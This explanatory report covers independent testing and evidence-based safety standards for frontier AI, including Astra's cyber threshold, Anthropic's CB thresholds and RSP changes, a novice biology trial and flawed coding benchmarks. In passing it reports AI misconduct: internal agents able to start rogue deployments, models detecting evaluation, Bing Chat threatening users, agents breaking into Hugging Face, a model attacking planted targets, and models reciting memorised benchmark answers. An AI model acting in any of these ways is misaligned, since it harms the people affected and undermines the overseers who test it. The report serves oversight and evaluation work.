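# Evidence-based AI safety standards and independent third-party testing

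## What outside testing of AI models is, and who does it

Outside testing of an AI model is testing by people who did not build it and who gain nothing if it passes. The idea comes from other industries, where independent laboratories check products against written standards. A standard sets out what a product must do or how a tester must check it. A safety standard is evidence-based when its requirements rest on measured risk and a test can show whether a product meets them. In AI, both the standards and the laboratories are new.

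Most testing effort goes into frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models get the most attention because they are also the newest, so people understand their abilities and risks least. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own safety tests. Some also let outsiders test their models, usually under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

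### First, second and third parties

The terms first-party, second-party and third-party come from conformity assessment, the older practice of showing that goods and services meet stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines its terms, classifies checks by who performs them. If the manufacturer of an electric coffee pot measures the heat of the element in its own laboratory, that is a first-party check. If a department store tries out a sample before placing an order, that is a second-party check, because the store has a user's interest in the pot. A third-party check is performed by someone who is independent of the manufacturer and has no user's interest in the pot.

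Under these definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the manufacturer and under its control still does first-party work. ISO/IEC also gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, which makes it doubtful that a government institute would count as a third party. Writers on AI generally ignore this. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, writes of "governments or other third parties". In AI, the term usually covers any body that did not develop the model, is not its customer, and has no stake in the result.

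ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from somebody else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A consulting firm that no AI company controls is independent in this sense, but people may doubt its impartiality if it earns money by promoting an AI company's products.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it lies about having finished a job.

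*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes testing from the statement of compliance that may follow it. A laboratory testing a coffee pot, for example, reports how hot the pot became, and somebody must then decide whether the result meets the standard. A written statement that the pot complies is a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer makes it and a certification if an outside body does. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. The US workplace safety regulator, for example, recognises private laboratories that check products for use at work, and continues to audit those laboratories.

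An audit is broader than a test. It checks an organisation's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. At the coffee-pot factory, an auditor might check the records to see whether every batch went through the heat test. At an AI company, an auditor might compare the published safety policy with what staff did before a release, and might also run some evaluations. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for work that draws on deep access to non-public information, and they judged that as of December 2025 it did not yet exist in the form they propose. The closest example they found was a review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of its models committing sabotage. They count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed grades of assurance.

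AI therefore has many evaluations, a few audits and almost no certification. Early on, before it changed its name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. In September 2026, evaluators told NPR that there were still no standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. When a company announces that outsiders have tested its new model, it normally means that they evaluated the model, not that anyone declared it safe.

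### What the tester examines

Carnahan and Phelps warn that a standard covering only the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord, and not the heating element, cannot show that the pot is safe. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a tester can examine the model, the deployed system or the organisation behind both.

The model is the trained network by itself, while the deployed system also includes whatever the company has put around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tools that let the model search the web and run code. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described how outside groups examining models for biological and cyber risks tested versions with and without safety measures. Tests without the safety measures show what the underlying model can do, and tests with them give a closer idea of what a member of the public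 could get out of it.

Testers can also examine the organisation itself, including how it protects its models from theft, who decides on releases, and how staff use models that never reach the public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, METR examined the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running outside their developer's control, but could not have made them highly robust. Tests of the companies' public products would hardly have settled that question, because the answer depends on what agents can do and get away with inside the company.

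Brundage and colleagues call the cord-and-element mistake an "abstraction error", which means mistaking a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. They want auditors to treat the company as the main unit of assessment, but according to their survey, current practice still concentrates on models.

### Why outsiders, and why not

A company that tests its own model has to judge whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Brundage and colleagues write that this puts safety teams under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where they think too much self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns. AI lacks the experienced regulator and decades of accident investigation that aviation had.

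Outsiders also try different things, because they bring other methods and don't hold the assumptions about how a model might fail that colleagues tend to share after months of work on it. There is some direct evidence for this. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. Nobody knows how often the developers' own staff would have found the same problems a little later.

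Then there is plain expertise. It takes a biologist to judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and governments hold secret information about weapons and hostile groups that no company has. Finally, customers, insurers and the public cannot examine these models for themselves. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details would help an attacker and others need an expert to interpret them. An independent body that reads the confidential material and reports on it can fill the gap, much as company auditors do for shareholders. (Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that would carry out such work, so they have an interest in the conclusion.)

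The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, holds that outside assessments complement internal testing but do not replace it, and gives three reasons. First, a developer's staff know the model and how they made it, and some tests need equipment that few outsiders have. Second, repeating a full set of tests takes computing power and specialist labour, and outsiders often have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Third, each additional person who sees training data or learns how to get around a safeguard could leak that information, so the Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum they need.

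The argument from knowledge is a good reason for developers and outsiders to cooperate, but not for outsiders to take a developer's word. The argument from speed is weaker, because the developer sets the release date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". The argument from secrecy is the most serious of the three. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors and hired hackers handle sensitive material under strict contracts, but leaked information about an AI model might help someone make a pathogen, which a leaked balance sheet would not.

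A particular outside test may not be worth having, since much depends on what the testers are required to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of outside assessors by its purpose.

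**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own tests. Assessors may rerun some of them, check that the method measures what it is supposed to, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. For example, OpenAI ran large experiments to find out whether a malicious actor could further train gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, until it became dangerous in fields such as biology or hacking. OpenAI believed few outsiders had the means to repeat these experiments, so it commissioned a review of its method instead. Over several weeks, it showed assessors its methods and results and collected their recommendations. It changed the experiments in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

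**Robustness** means testing the same safety claim in a different way. The assessors choose the method, or they attack the safeguards as a criminal would. For example, METR tested GPT-5 using its own "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

**Supplementation** means providing skills or staff the developer lacks. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers all requests, even harmful ones. The specialists tested it on biological scenarios they devised and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

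The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. It acknowledges that a reviewer who confirms safeguards only from documents sees them as the company designed them, and may never learn how they behave in operation.

"Third-party" is a poor term for supplementation. If the developer directs and controls the work, ISO/IEC would class it as first-party, no matter how eminent the specialists are. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term even more loosely, saying that sufficiently independent staff of the developer may carry out open-ended assessments. A reader who sees "third-party assessment" in a company's report needs to find out which of these activities it refers to and who was in charge.

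### The bodies that do the work

The field of outside AI testing consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, Andrew Freedman told NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies.

Government institutes, chiefly the British institute and CAISI, can draw on national-security expertise. Among the non-profit evaluators, METR concentrates on how well models work without supervision and SecureBio on biology. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", meaning signs that a model is covertly working against its developer's intentions. Commercial testers include Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5's hacking ability, and the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to take in Accenture staff as evaluators. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. The AI Evaluator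 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared the same month and asked that such evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. On its face, the evaluation arrangement with Accenture does not meet that condition.

Academics and other researchers can test a released model without asking anyone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without company involvement. Most evaluators have only this public access, according to Brundage and colleagues. They don't depend on the developer's goodwill, but they cannot see unreleased models or internal records.

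Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and NIST write the definitions and methods that others apply. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a short standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Schemes for accrediting AI evaluators are at an early stage.

OpenAI dates its support for outside evaluation of unreleased models to GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. The British institute began building its testing team that November. By August 2025 several outside groups were examining GPT-5 before its release. METR published its reviews of the gpt-oss methods and of Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, and its risk report on four companies in May 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR took part in an outside investigation. In September six companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent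 auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

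## What makes a safety standard evidence-based

An AI safety standard is evidence-based to the extent that evidence supports each of its parts. It needs the same parts as a standard written to keep people from burning their hands on coffee pots. That standard has to set a limit on something measurable, such as the temperature of the handle, and specify how a laboratory measures it and what the manufacturer must do with a pot that fails. If people keep burning themselves on pots that pass, somebody has to change the limit.

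| Part | Coffee pot | AI model and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The user burns a hand | The model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen |
| Indicator | Temperature of the handle | How much more often novices succeed at laboratory work with the model |
| Threshold | A maximum temperature | The largest increase that is acceptable without extra safeguards |
| Test | Run the pot for a fixed time, then measure | Compare novices who have the model with novices who don't |
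| Required response | Fix the pot before selling it | Add safeguards or withhold the model |
| Rule for revision | Lower the limit if burns continue | Change the threshold or the test when new evidence appears |

AI developers put most of these parts into a safety framework, the published policy in which a company states its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a common form, in which the company names a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company must add protections if a model has that capability, and can otherwise skip measures that would be difficult and expensive.

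### Where the chain can break

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the list of hazards may be incomplete. Experts can list every danger they can think of and still miss the one that matters, because nobody can foresee everything that a system more capable than people might do. A good record is limited reassurance. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. MIRI's objection applies to any list of hazards in any industry, though. It is a good reason to look beyond the list, but the dangers on the list still need testing.

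The indicator a standard uses may have little to do with the hazard. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because that is easy to measure. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in the EU's AI Act or in a US executive order of the time. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well. Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities.

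A threshold can be too vague to apply. Two careful assessors could easily disagree over what counts as a "substantial chance" of building a weapon, and no test will settle the disagreement if nobody has specified which result would meet the threshold. The test may also miss a capability, or stop being informative because every new model gets full marks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test may underestimate the harm they would do in use.

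The response may also fall short, either because safeguards fail or because a company that wrote its own framework decides not to follow it. Thresholds go out of date if nobody revises them, but a company that can revise its own threshold can raise it just as a model is about to cross it.

### Outcomes, processes and disclosures

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Disclosure is worth treating separately for AI, because a company can be required to run a test without being required to publish the result.

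A rule that requires a specific outcome needs the most evidence. One example is a ban on releasing any model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons. The people who write such a rule must show that the harm is plausible, that the limit is roughly right, and that a test can measure whether a model exceeds it. If they get this wrong, they either ban a useful product or allow a dangerous one.

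A process rule, such as a duty to commission outside tests before release, needs evidence that the process finds or reduces safety problems. The British and American government institutes have provided some by finding such problems in unreleased models, though nobody knows how many they missed. Standard-setters can write a process rule without knowing how dangerous the next model will be.

Disclosure rules need the least evidence to justify them. It is usually enough to show that outsiders lack information they could use and that publishing it would not itself do harm. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft browsing assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from them. Companies that choose what to disclose tend to choose what makes them look good,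 so the rule has to specify what companies must disclose.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

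On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended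 browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it is less clear whether it meets the exact definition. The first condition requires many systems, whereas OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also did not explain how much the experts had steered the work. The company used its judgement to reach a verdict, and it erred on the side of caution. Another assessor with the same results and definition might have hesitated to reach the same verdict.

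The verdict required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it had already paused some training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August while it tightened security. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists new restrictions including stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies of the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. On tests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch much of the rest. To see whether the model would attack anyone on its own initiative, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible tasks and left tempting targets nearby. Astra never went after the targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol,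 without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and planned to limit its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. The Critical level therefore delayed the model and restricted some of its uses, but did not keep it off the market. Release required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards did. Outsiders know how the safeguards scored, but *Path to Astra* gives no refusal rate below which OpenAI would have held the model back.

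### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. Both are harder to test than OpenAI's threshold for hacking, because testers can have a model attack a real browser in a closed laboratory, but they can't ask it to help build a real biological weapon.

In 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's lower threshold required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, to make and use such weapons. According to the California report, Anthropic added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company has since treated several models as having CB-1 capabilities, including Claude Opus 5. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's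 report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

In its June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the more powerful Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

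Whether CB-2 covers significant help for well-resourced attackers depends on its wording, which Anthropic changed in version 3.3 of its policy on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, the threshold previously described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but if ConductAtlas has the wording right, it looks more like a higher threshold, since a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and the new wording is more specific. But the change came shortly before the hard decision about Mythos 5 in June, and an outsider can't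 tell whether the old wording would have led to the same decision.

The outside group MCNAIR examined the evidence for a later model in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. According to the review, Anthropic used both automated tests and evaluations run by people, and concluded that the model could not replace the extremely specialised expertise that a new weapon requires. MCNAIR noted that this conclusion depended heavily on the evaluations run by people. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was from the May system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders who have the materials can rerun an automated test fairly easily, but they can seldom repeat weeks of work by specialists.

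### A trial that supports two readings

One large experiment has tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, which is the question behind CB-1. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

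That measure was the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. A developer could fairly report that its models had given novices no measurable advantage.

The other results, however, weakly favored the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people had finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

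The trial was too small to narrow this down. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Whether such a result should trigger safeguards depends on what the standard requires to be proved, and by whom. If a standard requires safeguards once a trial shows that AI helps novices, the developer need do nothing, because this trial doesn't show that. If it requires safeguards unless a trial rules out a doubling of success, the developer must act, because the interval runs past 2. If the trial only had to rule out a tripling, the same result would require no safeguards. Anyone who writes such a threshold has to state, before the results come in, what size of effect matters and which side bears the burden of proof.

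Developers have not been consistent in how they act on inconclusive evidence. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra while the evidence was incomplete. But Anthropic treated the CB-2 threshold as uncrossed for Mythos 5, even though it found the evidence unclear.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and more practised users might benefit more from it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder for everyone. The models date from mid-2025, so even a precise result would provide little evidence about Mythos 5.

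### How Anthropic changed the required response

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to attach a definite response to each capability threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, that each one required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

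Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, loosened that connection. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead emphasizes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and regular Risk Reports. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's first evaluation under the new version, these reports cover all the company's models, and Anthropic puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Under a change made in April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

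Anthropic moved from a rule about outcomes towards rules about process and disclosure. Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the promised safeguards were in place. Now the outsider has to decide whether a long argument about overall risk is convincing.

There is a reasonable case for part of this. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic evaluated under version 3.0, reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests, so the company had to rely on judgement in any case. A yes-or-no threshold is of little use once its test no longer distinguishes between models. But that is a reason to build better tests, and it does not explain why Anthropic qualified its promise to pause. People who defend such exceptions usually argue that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones will take the lead. They may be right,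 but testing the model cannot show that, and a rival's progress does not make Anthropic's model safer.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

Governments also have to act on incomplete evidence. The argument over how to do so became heated in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* observed that many of the people who had begun to call for "evidence-based policy" criticized the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

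In a 2024 statement, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before a law commits a government to far-reaching measures, because a law against a poorly understood danger may do more harm than good. They want researchers to study marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines, as Hong and colleagues did when they compared AI users with people who had only the internet. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible findings to responses, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears.

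Casper and colleagues reply that waiting does not by itself produce good evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and release what suits them, researchers prefer questions that are easy to measure, and the industry conducts or funds much of the research. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by insisting that the science was not yet settled. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had ties to technology companies that the statement did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties do not make its argument wrong.

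Casper and colleagues' proposal is more persuasive than their suspicions. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and commissioning independent risk assessments. They compared six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent assessments.

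Proponents say these requirements wouldn't burden developers much because the largest companies have already promised to do much of what they involve. They consider the burden of registration practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That argument is convincing for registration but less convincing for independent assessments, which take much more than paperwork.

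The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, and mainly about timing. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and they think a register of capable models might be useful. They wanted further study of who should disclose what, while Casper and colleagues would pass the disclosure rules now and learn from the results.

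After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a report on how California should govern AI. The resulting report, with Bommasani as one of its two lead writers, moved some way towards Casper's position. It takes no side on any particular bill, but recommends third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as ways to generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also count historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

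The nuclear comparison makes the case for prediction look stronger than it is. Physicists can explain how a bomb works, while the California report acknowledges that some experts think the gravest AI risks are decades away and others think they could arrive within months. Before Hong and colleagues released their results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both figures were far too high. Predictions should count as evidence, but those who rely on them should check how accurate earlier ones were.

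Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks neither AI development nor rules for it should wait for a mature science. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor, and drug regulators can demand trials, but the AI systems that cause the most concern do not exist yet, so nobody can study them. Clear evidence may arrive only once they are already dangerous. Karnofsky wants companies to develop safety frameworks the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. He asks critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

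This is a good argument for starting early, but it is weaker on how companies will learn. Users soon complain about a bad product, while a company with a bad safety framework may go years without a disaster and conclude that nothing is wrong. Frequent revision doesn't prove that a company is learning either. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, which is a very good result on one of Karnofsky's measures, but one of those five weakened the promise to pause. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that this change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A better measure would be whether a company had said in advance what evidence would justify a weaker requirement, and whether anyone outside the company had checked that the evidence existed.

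## How a test is designed, run and reported so that it counts as evidence

To produce evidence, an evaluator must decide which claim to test, choose tasks, bring out the model's full ability, repeat the test, score the answers and report the results. A mistake at any step can produce a precise-looking number that doesn't support the claim.

### The claim and the threat model

Evaluators should write down the claim before they design the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it does better than another model. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should give it the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should give each one the same tools and budget, even if that holds some of them back. To test safeguards, they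 need to use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. An evaluator who doesn't write down the claim first may use a result to support the wrong one, for example by treating a model's score in a low-budget, standardised comparison as the most it can do.

A good claim is also narrow. In May 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and it covers only tasks that resemble those in the institute's own collection. These conditions make the claim clumsier than "Claude can do 16 minutes of hacking", but they allow another laboratory to check it.

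An evaluator can also be tempted to choose the claim after seeing the results. To address this, *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, completed the guide in July 2026.

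To test a claim about danger, the evaluator also needs a threat model, a description of who might do harm, how, and where the AI would help them. Without one, a test may measure a skill that has little to do with the harm. In its first year, the AI Security Institute tried to derive its tests from threat models. If the threat was an inexperienced criminal, the prompts had to read like a novice's, and the institute suggested copying them from recordings of real novices. It also found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one kind did not show that the model was weak in the others.

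When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a safer substitute task. Experts have to confirm that success at the substitute would predict success at the dangerous one.

### Choosing tasks, and what faulty ones do to a score

Many evaluators start from public benchmarks. The International Network asks them to read individual questions where possible, instead of relying on the benchmark's description, and to check that it isn't so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two coding benchmarks show why someone should also check the answers.

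SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a real software project, asks it to repair the code, and uses hidden tests to check whether the repair works. Engineers had already screened its 500 problems in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too strict and failed correct repairs. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report had left out.

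The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that failed every faulty problem could score no more than about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Faulty problems accounted for a good part of the remaining gap to 100%, but observers might have taken the slow progress as a sign that models were reaching the limit of their ability.

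The audit also found contamination, which inflates scores. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers, or something close to them, were in the model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers to find out what they had memorised. Each could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the bug report and the repair when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the original repair can supply the name that the hidden tests require, while an equally skilled model that hasn't memorised it fails.

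OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. Leading models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were so lax that incomplete repairs passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

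The usual protection against contamination is to write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI did something similar for Astra by building a test from browser flaws that had only recently become public. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests publishing part of a benchmark and keeping the rest private. A model that does much better on the public part has probably been exposed to it before. However, few outsiders can check private tasks for mistakes, and finding the mistakes in public ones took several rounds of expert review.

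### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. If they do too little of it, they underestimate the model. The software around the model matters a great deal because it determines which tools the model can use, what it can keep track of during a long task, and whether it can retry after an error. The computing budget also matters. OpenAI cites tests of simulated attacks on computer networks in which AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator should report such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

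Refusals can have the same effect. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses gets a low score in biology, even if it could have answered them correctly. Evaluators therefore need to record whether safeguards were on and how many questions the model refused.

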